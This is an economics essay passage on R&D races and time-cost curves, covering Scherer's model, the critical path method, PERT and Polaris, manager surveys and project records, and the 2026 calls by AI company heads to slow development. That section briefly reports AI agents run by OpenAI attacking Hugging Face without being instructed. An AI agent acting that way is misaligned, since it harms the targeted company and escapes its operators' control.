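The firm in these examples collects the whole benefit of its product until a rival appears. In practice imitators copy new products, and users often gain far more than they pay. If the firm could collect only $25 million of the $100 million a year, and had no rival, it would take four years to finish the product. Society would then lose $100 million compared with the two-year schedule, the same amount it loses when fear of a rival makes the firm finish in one year.

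A race can correct this. If the danger of losing to a rival added $75 million to the value of a year's lead, the firm that collects $25 million would choose two years, the best duration for society. Whether competition makes research too fast therefore depends on how much of the benefit the firm fails to collect and how much of its prize it merely takes from rivals. Neither amount appears in a firm's accounts, and the answer probably differs between industries.

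Firms may also wait for each other. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two firms entering a growing market. Competition becomes either a race to be first or a war of attrition, in which each firm holds back. They are more likely to hold back when demand is very uncertain. Their combined profits are highest when neither races nor delays. The model implies that free imitation harms society, and that some racing can be good for society if buyers don't gain too much from imitation.

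An industry can also do too much research in total while each firm does too little. In the probability model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication of uncertain attempts is useful, but competing firms may duplicate too much. When different firms can discover different things, too many firms may enter even though each does less research than would be best for society.

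### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

If rivals are paying for speed that benefits neither of them, they should be willing to slow down together but not alone. In the example, two identical firms would each gain $300 million by sharing one two-year project, but nothing by racing to finish in five months. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies made public statements that closely fit this pattern.

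Employees spoke first, in July, when 1,386 people from leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

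On September 12, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that in July, agents run by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. He argued that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

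In the models of racing, the only waste is money, but Amodei was mainly concerned with harm to people outside the companies. A company that ignores such harm overvalues an earlier release even if it has no rivals, and competition makes the error larger.

Several rivals agreed with him. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea of pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a standards body that might eventually coordinate a slowdown. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. By Scherer's rule that is a poor choice, because the companies would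 still pay for the fast schedule but postpone the benefits.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with calls for a coordinated approach, writing that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) placed him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to these companies and earns more when they move faster.

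The agreement among the other companies is weak evidence that they are racing too fast, because firms can also gain by jointly restricting what they produce. On September 18, four AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under US antitrust law, accusing them of such a restriction. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' posts as acceptance. AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

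The steps companies take alone are more informative, because a company that acts alone can lose its position. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This delay and Meta's suggest that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks or months.

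The size of Anthropic's sacrifice is uncertain. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and will recover some of the lost time. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic released new models on November 9. It concedes that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic disclosed one in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

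## Critical path, PERT and the Polaris program

To apply Scherer's rule, a sponsor needs the time-cost curve of its own project. In the late 1950s, American planners developed two ways to compute a schedule from a list of a project's jobs. The critical path method came from the chemical industry and produces a time-cost curve. The Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) came from the US Navy's Polaris missile program and deals only with time. PERT became more famous because Polaris arrived years early and the Navy gave PERT much of the credit.

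### Jobs, paths and crash durations

As Kelley, Walker and Sayer recall in *The origins of CPM* (1989), the critical path method began in December 1956 as an exploratory project at the chemical company DuPont, which worked with the computer maker Remington Rand. Planners list every job in a project and the jobs that must finish before each one can start. The jobs form a network, and any chain of jobs from the beginning of the project to the end is a path. The path that takes the longest is called the critical path, because the project can't finish any sooner than that path allows. A delay to any job on it delays the whole project, while other jobs can usually slip a little without delaying the finish.

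*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) added costs to the network. For each job, planners estimate a normal duration, at which labor, equipment and materials cost least, and a crash duration, the shortest in which a crew could do the job. Planners rarely have enough data to draw a cost curve, so they usually assume that each week saved between the two durations costs the same. Project managers use the term "crashing" for shortening jobs at extra cost to finish a project sooner.

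A hypothetical project has four jobs.

| Job | Can start after | Normal duration | Crash duration | Cost of each week saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Project start | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | $10,000 |
| B | Project start | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | $15,000 |
| C | Job A | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | $25,000 |
| D | Job B | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Cannot be shortened |

At normal durations, the path through A and C takes 11 weeks and the path through B and D takes 10, so the project takes 11. To shorten the project by a week, a planner finds the cheapest way to cut a week from every path that is currently longest.

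| Project duration | Jobs shortened by a week | Cost of this week saved | Total added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | None | | $0 |
| 10 weeks | A | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 9 weeks | A and B | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| 8 weeks | B and C | $40,000 | $75,000 |

To save the first week, the planner only has to shorten the path through A and C, and A is the cheaper of the two jobs to shorten. Both paths then take 10 weeks, so the planner has to shorten one job on each. Once the second week is saved, A is at its minimum, so the planner has to shorten C instead. At eight weeks B is also at its minimum and D can't be shortened, so the project can't go any faster.

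A manager who crashed every job that could be shortened would spend $100,000 and still need eight weeks. The extra $25,000 would only make C finish a week before D.

These figures leave out overheads such as rent and administration. If overheads cost $20,000 a week, the first week saved lowers the total cost by $10,000, the second raises it by $5,000 and the third raises it by $20,000. The minimum efficient time is therefore 10 weeks.

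### Why the curve is convex

Each job in the example has a constant price per week saved, yet the price of shortening the project rises from $10,000 to $25,000 to $40,000. The planner uses up the cheap jobs first. Shortening one path also leaves other paths just as long, so each further week saved requires paying to shorten more paths at once.

If the cost of each job in a network rises in a straight line as the job is shortened, a later week saved never costs less than an earlier one. Suppose the planner takes the cheapest 11-week and 9-week schedules and gives every job the average of its two durations. No path can then take longer than 10 weeks. The 11-week schedule adds no cost and the 9-week schedule adds $35,000, so the averaged schedule adds $17,500. The cheapest 10-week schedule can't add more than that, and here it adds only $10,000. The same argument works for any pair of schedules.

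Large networks have too many paths for a planner to compare by hand. In *A Network Flow Computation for Project Cost Curves* (1961), Fulkerson, a mathematician at RAND, outlined a method that computes the cheapest schedule for every feasible duration. It treats the jobs on the longest paths as pipes. Each pipe's capacity is the cost of shortening that job by a week, and a job already at its minimum duration has unlimited capacity. The largest flow from start to finish equals the lowest cost of taking a week off every longest path.

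In the example, the 10-week schedule has two longest paths. A limits the flow on one to 10,000 and B limits the flow on the other to 15,000, so shortening the project to nine weeks costs $25,000. At nine weeks A has unlimited capacity, so C limits the flow on the first path to 25,000, and shortening the project to eight weeks costs another $40,000. At eight weeks nothing limits the flow through B and D, so the project has reached its shortest duration.

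The computation also has to allow jobs that were shortened earlier to get longer again. In an example in *Scheduling in Project Networks*, Fulkerson (1964) cut a project from 11 time units to 3. One job's best duration fell from 2 to 0, then returned to 1 in the last step. This can happen when the jobs before and after it also belong to other paths. Shortening both by a week takes one week off each of the other paths but two weeks off the path that contains all three. The middle job can then take a week longer, and the sponsor recovers part of what it paid to shorten it.

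### All-or-nothing choices

The flow method works only if managers can shorten each job by any amount up to its limit. In a discussion of the 1959 paper, Kelley gave concrete as a counterexample. A builder can choose ordinary or quick-setting concrete, with no curing time in between.

Suppose that all of a project's jobs lie on one path and that managers have two such choices, one that saves three weeks for $30,000 and one that saves two weeks for $28,000. Saving two weeks then costs $28,000, three costs $30,000, and four or five costs $58,000. The third week adds $2,000, the fourth $28,000 and the fifth nothing, so the cost curve isn't convex. Choosing the option with the lowest cost per week also fails, because a sponsor who needs only two weeks would pay $30,000 instead of $28,000.

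In a small case, the combinations are easy to check one by one, but 50 choices of this kind have more than a quadrillion. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. In practice, Kelley treated durations as continuous, solved that easier problem, and rounded the results to real options.

### DuPont's first tests

DuPont's first full test covered the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of six engineers divided into 393 jobs. The traditional scheduling group had already set a completion date. Kelley and Walker reported that the computed schedules were two months shorter at no extra cost, and that cutting another two months would add only 1 percent to the variable direct cost. The second cut would cost so little because only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. They thought a manager without this information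 would demand many times as much money and speed up every job.

The first two months may reflect padding in the original date, as Kelley and Walker acknowledged. In that case the plant's schedule lay above its time-cost curve, and better planning was enough to shorten it. The 1 percent figure is only a calculation, because DuPont didn't use the team's schedules to run the project. It also depends on the engineers' guesses about how much extra labor and crowding larger crews would cause. Scherer criticized such studies for this reliance on diminishing returns to manpower.

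A schedule can also require more workers than the company has. In one case the schedule needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and fitting the work to eight lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent.

A later test, on maintenance at DuPont's Louisville plant, produced measured results. The plant had to stop production for maintenance many times a year, and the output lost during a stoppage cost far more than the maintenance work. After the plant adopted the method, the average stoppage fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly because of better planning. Kelley and Walker expected crashing the critical jobs to reduce it to 78. The plant's repair crews mostly repeated known jobs, so they could estimate durations much better than a research team could.

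### Three estimates for every task

The U.S. Navy's Special Projects Office ran the Polaris program to develop nuclear missiles that submarines could launch from underwater. The office had to coordinate about 3,000 contractors and agencies, and its managers tracked their progress on milestone charts. According to the office's *Program Evaluation Research Task* (1958), a subsystem could be reported in "good shape" on these charts while a minor delay was about to hold up something important. On January 27, 1958, the office began to develop PERT with the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton and the missile's builder, Lockheed.

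PERT uses the same kind of network as the critical path method, but engineers give three estimates for each task. These are an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b. Planners combine them as

expected duration = (a + 4m + b) / 6

variance = ((b − a) / 6)²

The variance measures how uncertain the duration is. If a task will most likely take 5 weeks but could take as few as 4 or as many as 12, its expected duration is 6 weeks and its variance is 1.78. The long pessimistic estimate pulls the expected duration above the most likely one.

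Planners find the path with the longest total expected duration, then add up the variances of its tasks. Nine such tasks in a row would take 54 weeks on average, with a variance of 16 and so a standard deviation of 4 weeks. If the delays are independent and the total roughly follows a bell curve, the team has about an 84 percent chance of finishing within 58 weeks.

This calculation ignores all the other paths, so it understates how long a project will take. Suppose two paths each independently take 8 or 12 weeks with equal probability. Each averages 10 weeks, so PERT gives an estimate of 10 weeks. But the project finishes only when both paths do, and at least one of them takes 12 weeks in three cases out of four. The true average is 11 weeks, and with five such paths it is almost 12.

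Kelley and Walker pointed out this bias in 1959, and Fulkerson noted that replacing uncertain durations with their averages always gives an optimistic estimate. Later, *PERT Completion Times Revisited* simulated two textbook examples to show the size of the errors and questioned whether PERT's estimates of project duration were useful at all.

Crashing a project can make the error larger because more paths end up tied for longest. In the four-job example, suppose that each path is independently as likely to finish a week early as a week late. The plan for 11 weeks then takes 11.25 on average, and the plan for 10 takes 10.5, so the sponsor pays $10,000 to save an average of three-quarters of a week. A time-cost curve that ignores this uncertainty understates the cost of the first week saved.

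The first version of PERT did not produce a time-cost curve. The Navy's team wrote that it had found no satisfactory way to combine time, resources and technical performance in a single measure, so it dealt with time alone. PERT could show a Polaris manager which late task threatened the deadline, but not the cheapest way to save a month.

### How Polaris arrived early

The Polaris program officially began in December 1956. The first target was to have missiles in service in 1963, with full capability by 1965. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the government moved the date for putting the system to sea from 1963 to December 1960, according to the Naval Submarine League. The submarine *George Washington* left on the first patrol on November 15, 1960, with 16 missiles.

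*The Polaris program*, a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, calls this five years ahead of the original schedule. That figure appears to compare the first submarine with the 1965 date for full capability. The first patrol was two to three years ahead of the 1963 target and a few weeks ahead of the date set after Sputnik.

The Navy saved time on the submarine by adapting one that it was already building, the attack submarine *Scorpion*. Shipbuilders added a section for the missiles, which made it almost 50% larger, according to the U.S. Navy. In most accounts, the shipyard cut the hull in two, but the naval writer Norman Polmar believes that the yard only reused material (Naval Gazing, 2021).

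The program also accepted a less capable missile at first, the A1, which had a range of 1,200 nautical miles against an objective of 1,500. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship and weapons command, describes the A1 as a missile for early deployment, with the better A2 in development at the same time. The A2 reached 1,500 nautical miles. Some of the time saved therefore came from postponing performance, and the 1960 missile was not the same product as the one planned for 1963.

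Polaris also relied heavily on overlap. In the summer of 1956 the physicist Edward Teller argued that a one-megaton warhead light enough for a small missile would be feasible within five years, and asked why the Navy would "use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system". The program committed to such a warhead before Livermore had shown it was possible. The Navy ordered the *George Washington* on December 31, 1957, about nine months before the first test missile flew. According to *Lockheed UGM-27 Polaris*, that flight and five others failed before the first complete success in April 1959. If the missile had needed a major redesign, the Navy might have had a finished submarine without missiles.

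The Polaris program tried several approaches in parallel for its hardest components. Scherer reports that the developers tested numerous materials for a strong, light rocket motor casing and several ways of steering the missile by redirecting its exhaust. Several of the steering methods worked, so the developers could choose among them, but they had paid for more solutions than they needed.

### Did PERT make Polaris faster?

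The Navy credited PERT with speeding up Polaris while the program was still under way. In January 1960, ten months before the first patrol, its personnel magazine ran an article titled *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (All Hands, 1960), in which "SP" meant the Special Projects Office. The software company Tallyfy still repeats the claim in its guide *PERT in project management explained plainly*, which says that experts credited PERT with shortening the program by two years.

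The timing makes it unlikely that PERT saved the Polaris program two years. The Navy had already ordered the submarine when work on PERT began, and in July 1958 it was only starting to apply the method to selected subsystems. The target date set after Sputnik was also about two years earlier than the original 1963 target, so the supposed saving may simply be the result of changing the target.

In *The Polaris System Development*, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky (1972) treated PERT largely as a device for protecting the program from outside interference. Laufer and Russell (2014) quote the interviews in which he asked who had used PERT's data. None of the contractors' executives had, but many thought the Navy's technical officers did. The officers said they had not and named the program evaluators as the users. The evaluators named the Navy's representatives at the plants, who also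 thought it must have been someone else.

People may forget which reports they read years earlier, so the interviews can't prove that PERT never changed a decision. But a method that saved two years should have had at least one group of regular users. MITRE, a nonprofit organization that advised the Air Force, described the Navy as using a separate network for each contractor. If so, the Navy would have had trouble finding the critical path of the whole program, because a path can run from one contractor's work to another's.

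Sapolsky concluded that PERT had nothing directly to do with the program's technical success. He found that technical managers at the U.S. Navy Special Projects Office stopped resisting PERT when they realized that the admiral in charge, William Raborn, wanted only the appearance of adopting it. His account is consistent with the office's own instructions from 1965 or later, which explain its uniform rules for PERT by noting that the Secretary of Defense's staff was paying very close attention to management techniques.

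Sapolsky found, however, that the office's reputation for modern management helped it win money and priority and kept auditors away. PERT may therefore have helped Polaris arrive early by reassuring Congress and the Pentagon, even if nobody used it to schedule the work. Other organizations that copied the method for its calculations would not have gained that benefit.

### What the networks leave out

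Planners who use either method assume that every task will eventually succeed. PERT's pessimistic estimate is still a time in which the task gets done. An engineer can lengthen it to allow for failure, but the formula gives it a weight of one-sixth whether failure is likely or remote. The Navy's team wrote in its 1958 report that research projects have few precedents and that unpredictable results force frequent changes of plan. Even for DuPont's chemical plant, planners had to change about 40 percent of the plan within a few weeks, partly because of design changes.

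Standard networks also misrepresent parallel approaches, because they let a task start only when every task leading into it has finished. If planners add a second motor casing to the network, the project has to wait for both, even though the team needs only one that works. In the network, the second casing therefore adds cost and can delay completion but not speed it up.

The sponsor can have the team try casing designs one after another, or pay more to try several at once and probably finish sooner. That choice doesn't appear in a network that shows the casing as a single task. Later planners developed networks that allow for failure and alternative routes, but someone still has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

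*Lost Roots* argues that the projects that gave rise to modern project management succeeded through parallel trials and repeated modification, because nobody knew how to reach their goals. It traces the later emphasis on planning and control to the Department of Defense in the 1960s. On this account, the methods that spread after Polaris suit building a chemical plant better than developing a new missile. Planners can compute a reliable time-cost curve for work that people have done before, but for research they first have to judge how likely each approach is to succeed.

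## Surveys and records of industrial projects

Economists have also tried to estimate time-cost curves from companies' completed projects. Some asked managers what the same project would have cost at other speeds, and most of the resulting estimates imply that cutting the duration by 1 percent raises the cost by 1 to 2 percent. Others compared the recorded costs and durations of many projects and found that the slower ones usually cost more. These findings differ mostly because the two methods hold different things constant.

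### Asking managers about other speeds

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues produced an early set of estimates. In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) complained that economists had little or no information on how much sooner a company could bring a product to market by spending more. They gathered data on 29 product innovations and estimated a time-cost curve for each. For projects that companies carried out in close to the shortest possible time, the median elasticity was 1.75.

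At that elasticity, a company that cuts the duration by 10 percent pays about 20 percent more. The elasticity also gives the price of a month directly. For small changes,

cost of the next month saved = elasticity × average spending per month

A project that costs $12 million over 24 months spends an average of $0.5 million a month. At an elasticity of 1.75, finishing one month sooner therefore adds about $0.9 million to the cost. By Scherer's rule, the company should do so only if a month of the finished product's benefits is worth more than that. At an elasticity of 0.5, finishing a month sooner would add about $0.25 million.

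The group made a similar comparison for its own sample in a second chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*. They calculated how long each company should have taken to maximize its expected profit and compared this with how long it took. They noted that the calculation holds only if the managers' estimates were correct. They also studied how much companies overlapped the stages of each project and how this related to the project's costs.

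### Teece's curve

The economist David Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, studied 20 projects in which companies set up manufacturing plants abroad with American technology. He had five combinations of time and cost for each project. One was the real outcome, and the other four were estimates of what the same project would have cost on other schedules. He fitted a curve to the five points:

C = V × e^(φ / (T/α − 1))

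Here α is the shortest possible duration, which no amount of money can reduce. V is the cost that the project approaches as the company takes more and more time, and φ sets how strongly cost rises when the company hurries. As the duration T gets close to α, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the cost grows without limit. The curve's elasticity is

elasticity = φ × (T/α) / (T/α − 1)²

Suppose a plant has a V of $50 million, an α of 20 months and a φ of 0.1.

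| Duration | Total cost | Elasticity at this duration | Cost of each month saved, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | $55.3 million | 0.2 | |
| 30 months | $61.1 million | 0.6 | $0.6 million |
| 25 months | $74.6 million | 2.0 | $2.7 million |
| 22 months | $135.9 million | 11 | $20.4 million |

The elasticity depends on how fast the company is already working. At twice the shortest possible duration, shortening the project further adds little to the cost. At 1.25 times the shortest duration, cutting the time by another 1 percent adds 2 percent to the cost. In this example, the elasticity passes 1 at about 27 months.

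Teece found an elasticity above 1 in 15 of the 20 projects. In those 15, finishing a month sooner would have cost more than an average month of spending. The elasticities were higher for technology that nobody had yet commercialized, for larger projects and for larger firms. The first result fits the theory, because overlap wastes more money when engineers still have a lot to learn. The other two are harder to interpret. Large projects may need more coordination, or large firms may work closer to the shortest possible duration, where every curve of this form is steep. Large firms also tend to run the large projects, and 20 cases are too few to separate the effects of project size and firm size with confidence.

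Teece's method has a great advantage over McNutt's comparison of defense projects because every point on a curve refers to the same plant and company. But four of the five points are opinions. A manager who has just built a plant in 30 months may know fairly well what it would have cost to build it in 27, but can only guess the cost of building it in 18.

With a positive φ, the formula also makes cost fall as the duration grows, however slow the project already is. The fitted curve can therefore show that going faster would have added almost nothing to a project's cost, but not that it would have lowered the cost. Managers may also miss such savings. Someone who ran a project will probably assume that its actual cost was about the lowest possible at that speed, and so will put the real outcome on the curve even if it lay well above it.

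### Reviews and software estimates

In *The time-cost tradeoff in research and development*, Graves (1989) reviewed the published estimates and found that most elasticities fell in a wide range, from 1 to 2.

Estimates for software differ even more. The engineer Barry Boehm used records of 63 projects to build a model called COCOMO, which predicts the person-months a program will take. In his 1981 version, a team that aims to finish in 75 percent of the normal schedule needs 23 percent more effort, an elasticity of about 0.7. The later COCOMO II raised the extra effort to 43 percent, according to Softstar Systems, which sells estimating software. This is an elasticity of about 1.2.

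Softstar's example is a program that needs 42.3 person-months and would normally take 12.1 months with a team of three or four. With the COCOMO II penalty for shortened schedules, finishing in about nine months takes 60 person-months and a team of almost seven. Boehm thought that teams could hardly ever finish in less than about three-quarters of the normal schedule, however much they spent. His 1981 model also penalized slow schedules, so a team that took 60 percent longer than normal needed 10 percent more effort.

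Lawrence Putnam, who studied US Army software projects in the 1970s, concluded that the effort needed to write a program of a given size rises with the fourth power of the speed of development, an elasticity of 4. Finishing in 75 percent of the time would then take more than three times the effort, compared with 23 or 43 percent more in Boehm's models. Halving the schedule would multiply the effort by 16.

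McNutt's defense projects gave the same exponent as Putnam's data but with the opposite sign, probably because McNutt's projects ranged from simple to very hard, whereas Putnam compared programs of equal size. Putnam's exponent is still hard to believe for large changes in schedule, because it implies that a team could cut its effort by 94 percent by taking twice as long, and Boehm's models contain no such saving.

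### Japanese and American companies

Companies that develop products faster can also spend less on them. In the 1980s many Americans believed that Japanese firms developed products more quickly than American firms did. Mansfield (1988) tested this in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* by asking 50 Japanese and 75 American firms how long innovations took in each country, from the start of applied research to the first sale, and what they cost. The table gives his ratios as percentages.

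| Industry | Extra time taken by US firms, as US firms estimated it | As Japanese firms estimated it | Extra cost to US firms, as US firms estimated it | As Japanese firms estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 4% | −4% | 2% | 14% |
| Rubber | 16% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Machinery | 17% | 23% | 21% | 28% |
| Metals | −1% | 18% | −5% | 10% |
| Electrical equipment | 3% | 42% | 4% | 32% |
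| Instruments | 0% | 38% | 23% | 40% |
| All six | 6% | 18% | 10% | 23% |

If American and Japanese firms had been on the same time-cost curve, with an elasticity of 1.75, the American firms would have taken 18 percent longer and spent about 25 percent less. According to the Japanese estimates, the American firms spent 23 percent more, so the Japanese firms were on a lower curve.

The two groups disagreed about the size of the gap, partly because executives sometimes had to guess their rivals' times and costs. Mansfield avoided this problem with a second sample of 30 matched pairs of firms, in which each firm reported only its own figures. In this sample, Japanese firms had an advantage only in innovations that used technology from outside the company. They finished these in about 25 percent less time than innovations from their own laboratories, and at about half the cost. American firms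 spent almost the same amount of time and money on both kinds.

Mansfield linked this to how the firms spent their money. American firms spent 17 percent of an innovation's cost on marketing before launch, compared with 8 percent for Japanese firms, which spent almost twice as large a share on tooling and factories. He calculated that American firms could have removed about 60 percent of the Japanese cost advantage by cutting marketing to the Japanese share. His companion paper, *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* (1988), which draws on about 200 firms, attributes much of the American problem to a failure to use outside technology as quickly and effectively as Japan did.

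Comparisons between firms therefore reflect differences in skill as well as in how much each firm rushed. An American manager trying to match the Japanese could have saved both time and money by copying their methods, but hiring more engineers while keeping the old methods would have saved time only at a higher cost.

### Records of oil and gas plants

Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida repeated Teece's test with records of finished projects in place of managers' estimates. They studied 459 oil and gas investments from 1997 to 2010, about 88 percent of which had a negative time-cost elasticity. On average, a company could have saved $6.3 million on a project by finishing it one month sooner. Only 12 percent of the projects showed time compression diseconomies, the extra cost of building something up faster. Management scholars treat these diseconomies as a reason rivals can't quickly copy a company's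 assets.

They changed the earlier approach in two ways. First, they included overheads that grow with time. The next table adds overheads of $1 million a month to the example of Teece's curve.

| Duration | Direct cost | Overheads | Total cost | Elasticity, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 months | $53.4 million | $50 million | $103.4 million | |
| 40 months | $55.3 million | $40 million | $95.3 million | −0.4 |
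| 31 months | $60.0 million | $31 million | $91.0 million | −0.2 |
| 25 months | $74.6 million | $25 million | $99.6 million | 0.4 |
| 22 months | $135.9 million | $22 million | $157.9 million | 3.6 |

The total cost is now lowest at about 31 months, the minimum efficient time. At that point, cutting another month adds as much to the direct cost as it removes from the overheads. The shortest possible duration here is 20 months, but the cost would be infinite. Higher overheads shorten the minimum efficient time because each month cut saves more. With overheads of $3 million a month, it would be about 27 months.

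The second change allowed for differences in ability between companies. Suppose a less capable company builds the same plant. Its shortest possible duration (24 months) and its V ($60 million) are both a fifth higher, and its overheads are the same. Its cheapest schedule takes about 37 months and costs about $109 million. Neither company would save money by changing its speed. But a researcher who compared the two plants without allowing for ability would find that the company that took 31 months spent $18 million less, and would calculate an elasticity of about −1.

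The large share of negative elasticities is surprising even after these changes. A company that goes slower than its minimum efficient time pays more and starts earning later. Oil companies know how to build plants and have good reason to avoid this, so they may be unable to go faster at the cost the estimates imply. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida call the lost time inefficiencies or frictions, and found that companies used time more efficiently if they had more experienced management, invested more in research or were larger. Projects in richer and politically more stable countries also used time more efficiently.

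The last two results suggest that some of the lost time was outside the companies' control. If a government takes a year longer to issue a permit, the plant is finished later and costs more, but the company could not have recovered that year by adding workers. Unplanned problems have the same effect. The $6.3 million is therefore best read as the cost of an average month of delay. A company would save the full amount only if it could remove the cause of the delay at no cost.

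Some differences in difficulty may also remain. For example, a database may not record that one of two refineries of the same size needed deeper foundations because of the ground it stands on. This bias should be far smaller than in McNutt's data, because plants of a known type are much more alike than a truck and a stealth fighter, but it works in the same direction.

Very complex refineries were an exception. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 452 plants, hurrying these projects raised their cost on average. A very complex refinery has more units that engineers must design to fit together, so a company probably has more ways to waste money by starting work too soon. As with Teece's result for technology that nobody had yet commercialized, speed cost most on the projects closest to research.

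### Defense contractors' own research

Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, analyzed records of 4,294 completed research projects at American defense contractors. Contractors report the research they choose to do outside their government contracts because the Defense Department reimburses part of the cost. The projects were small, and the typical one occupied about one professional for 1.4 years.

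| Type of project | Number | Typical duration | Typical staff | Time-cost elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 66 | 1.8 years | 0.8 | −1.27 |
| Applied research | 1,070 | 1.6 years | 0.8 | −1.08 |
| Development | 2,598 | 1.4 years | 1.2 | −0.91 |
| Studies of new system concepts | 560 | 1.1 years | 1.2 | −0.87 |

Lichtenberg reported these elasticities with the opposite sign, as the percentage by which cost rises when a project takes 1 percent longer. He measured cost only in years of professional work, which leaves out equipment and materials. Wages made up slightly less than half of research spending.

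Since cost here is staff multiplied by time, the elasticity would be −1 if short and long projects had equal numbers of staff. The figures in the table therefore show only how staffing differed with project length. A basic research project that lasted 1 percent longer had about 0.27 percent more people, and a development project that lasted 1 percent longer had about 0.09 percent fewer. For the elasticity to reach the 1.75 that Mansfield and colleagues found, a project that was 1 percent shorter would need about 2.75 percent more people, and nothing in these records comes near that. Contractors evidently didn't staff short projects heavily to make them short, and most short projects were probably smaller pieces of work.

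His data also show that a project's recorded duration is weak evidence of the duration anyone chose. For some projects he could compare the planned completion date with the actual one. The errors varied most for basic research, where a project one standard deviation from its plan took about 1.8 times as long as planned, or a little over half the planned time. For development the factor was about 1.6. The chance that an unfinished development project would soon finish rose for about a year and a half and then declined, as one would expect if the easy projects finish first and leave the hard ones running.

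Spending tended to rise as projects went on. For their unfinished projects, contractors planned to spend about 30 percent more in the next year than they had spent in an average year so far. About half of that increase may be optimism, since planned spending exceeded actual spending by about 14 percent. The rest fits a model by the economists Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, in which a firm saves money by starting slowly and spending more as success gets closer. Scherer's cheapest schedules also had small early batches and large later ones. The data did not confirm the model's other prediction, that spending should rise less in more uncertain projects.

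### Why surveys and records disagree

Teece's managers described one plant, built by one company, at several speeds, which isolates the effect of hurrying. The records compare different plants and different companies, so they also reflect differences in skill, luck and difficulty, which tend to make slower projects more expensive. Both sets of results could be correct for the same industry. In the example of the two companies, each manager would say that finishing six months sooner costs more, and the records would still show the faster plant costing $18 million less.

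The methods also cover different parts of the curve. Mansfield and colleagues took their median from projects already close to their shortest possible time, where speed is bound to be expensive. Many of the oil and gas plants seem to have taken longer than their minimum efficient time. A manager therefore needs to know which side of that point a project is on. If work often stops while people wait for permits, decisions or parts, removing the waits probably saves both time and money. If the crews on the critical path are already busy, the survey estimates are a better guide, and saving another month will probably cost more than the project spends in an average month.

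The records give a reason for caution about surveys. If companies commonly build plants more slowly than the cheapest schedule, the managers surveyed work at such companies too, and some of them probably overlooked ways to finish sooner for less money. Their estimates would then overstate the cost of saving the first few months. Their estimates for saving further months would be more accurate, because the company would already have removed its avoidable delays.

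### Unsolved problems and large cuts in time

None of these projects closely resembles a crash program at the frontier of research. Teece's companies were transferring existing technology, and the oil companies were building familiar kinds of plants. Lichtenberg's sample includes basic research, but it has only 66 projects, each with less than one full-time professional, and covers only projects that the contractors completed. In Scherer's model, much of the cost of hurrying comes from approaches that fail or turn out to be unnecessary, and records of finished projects omit most of those approaches. The contractors' projects were also too small to push up researchers' pay, as a national program may.

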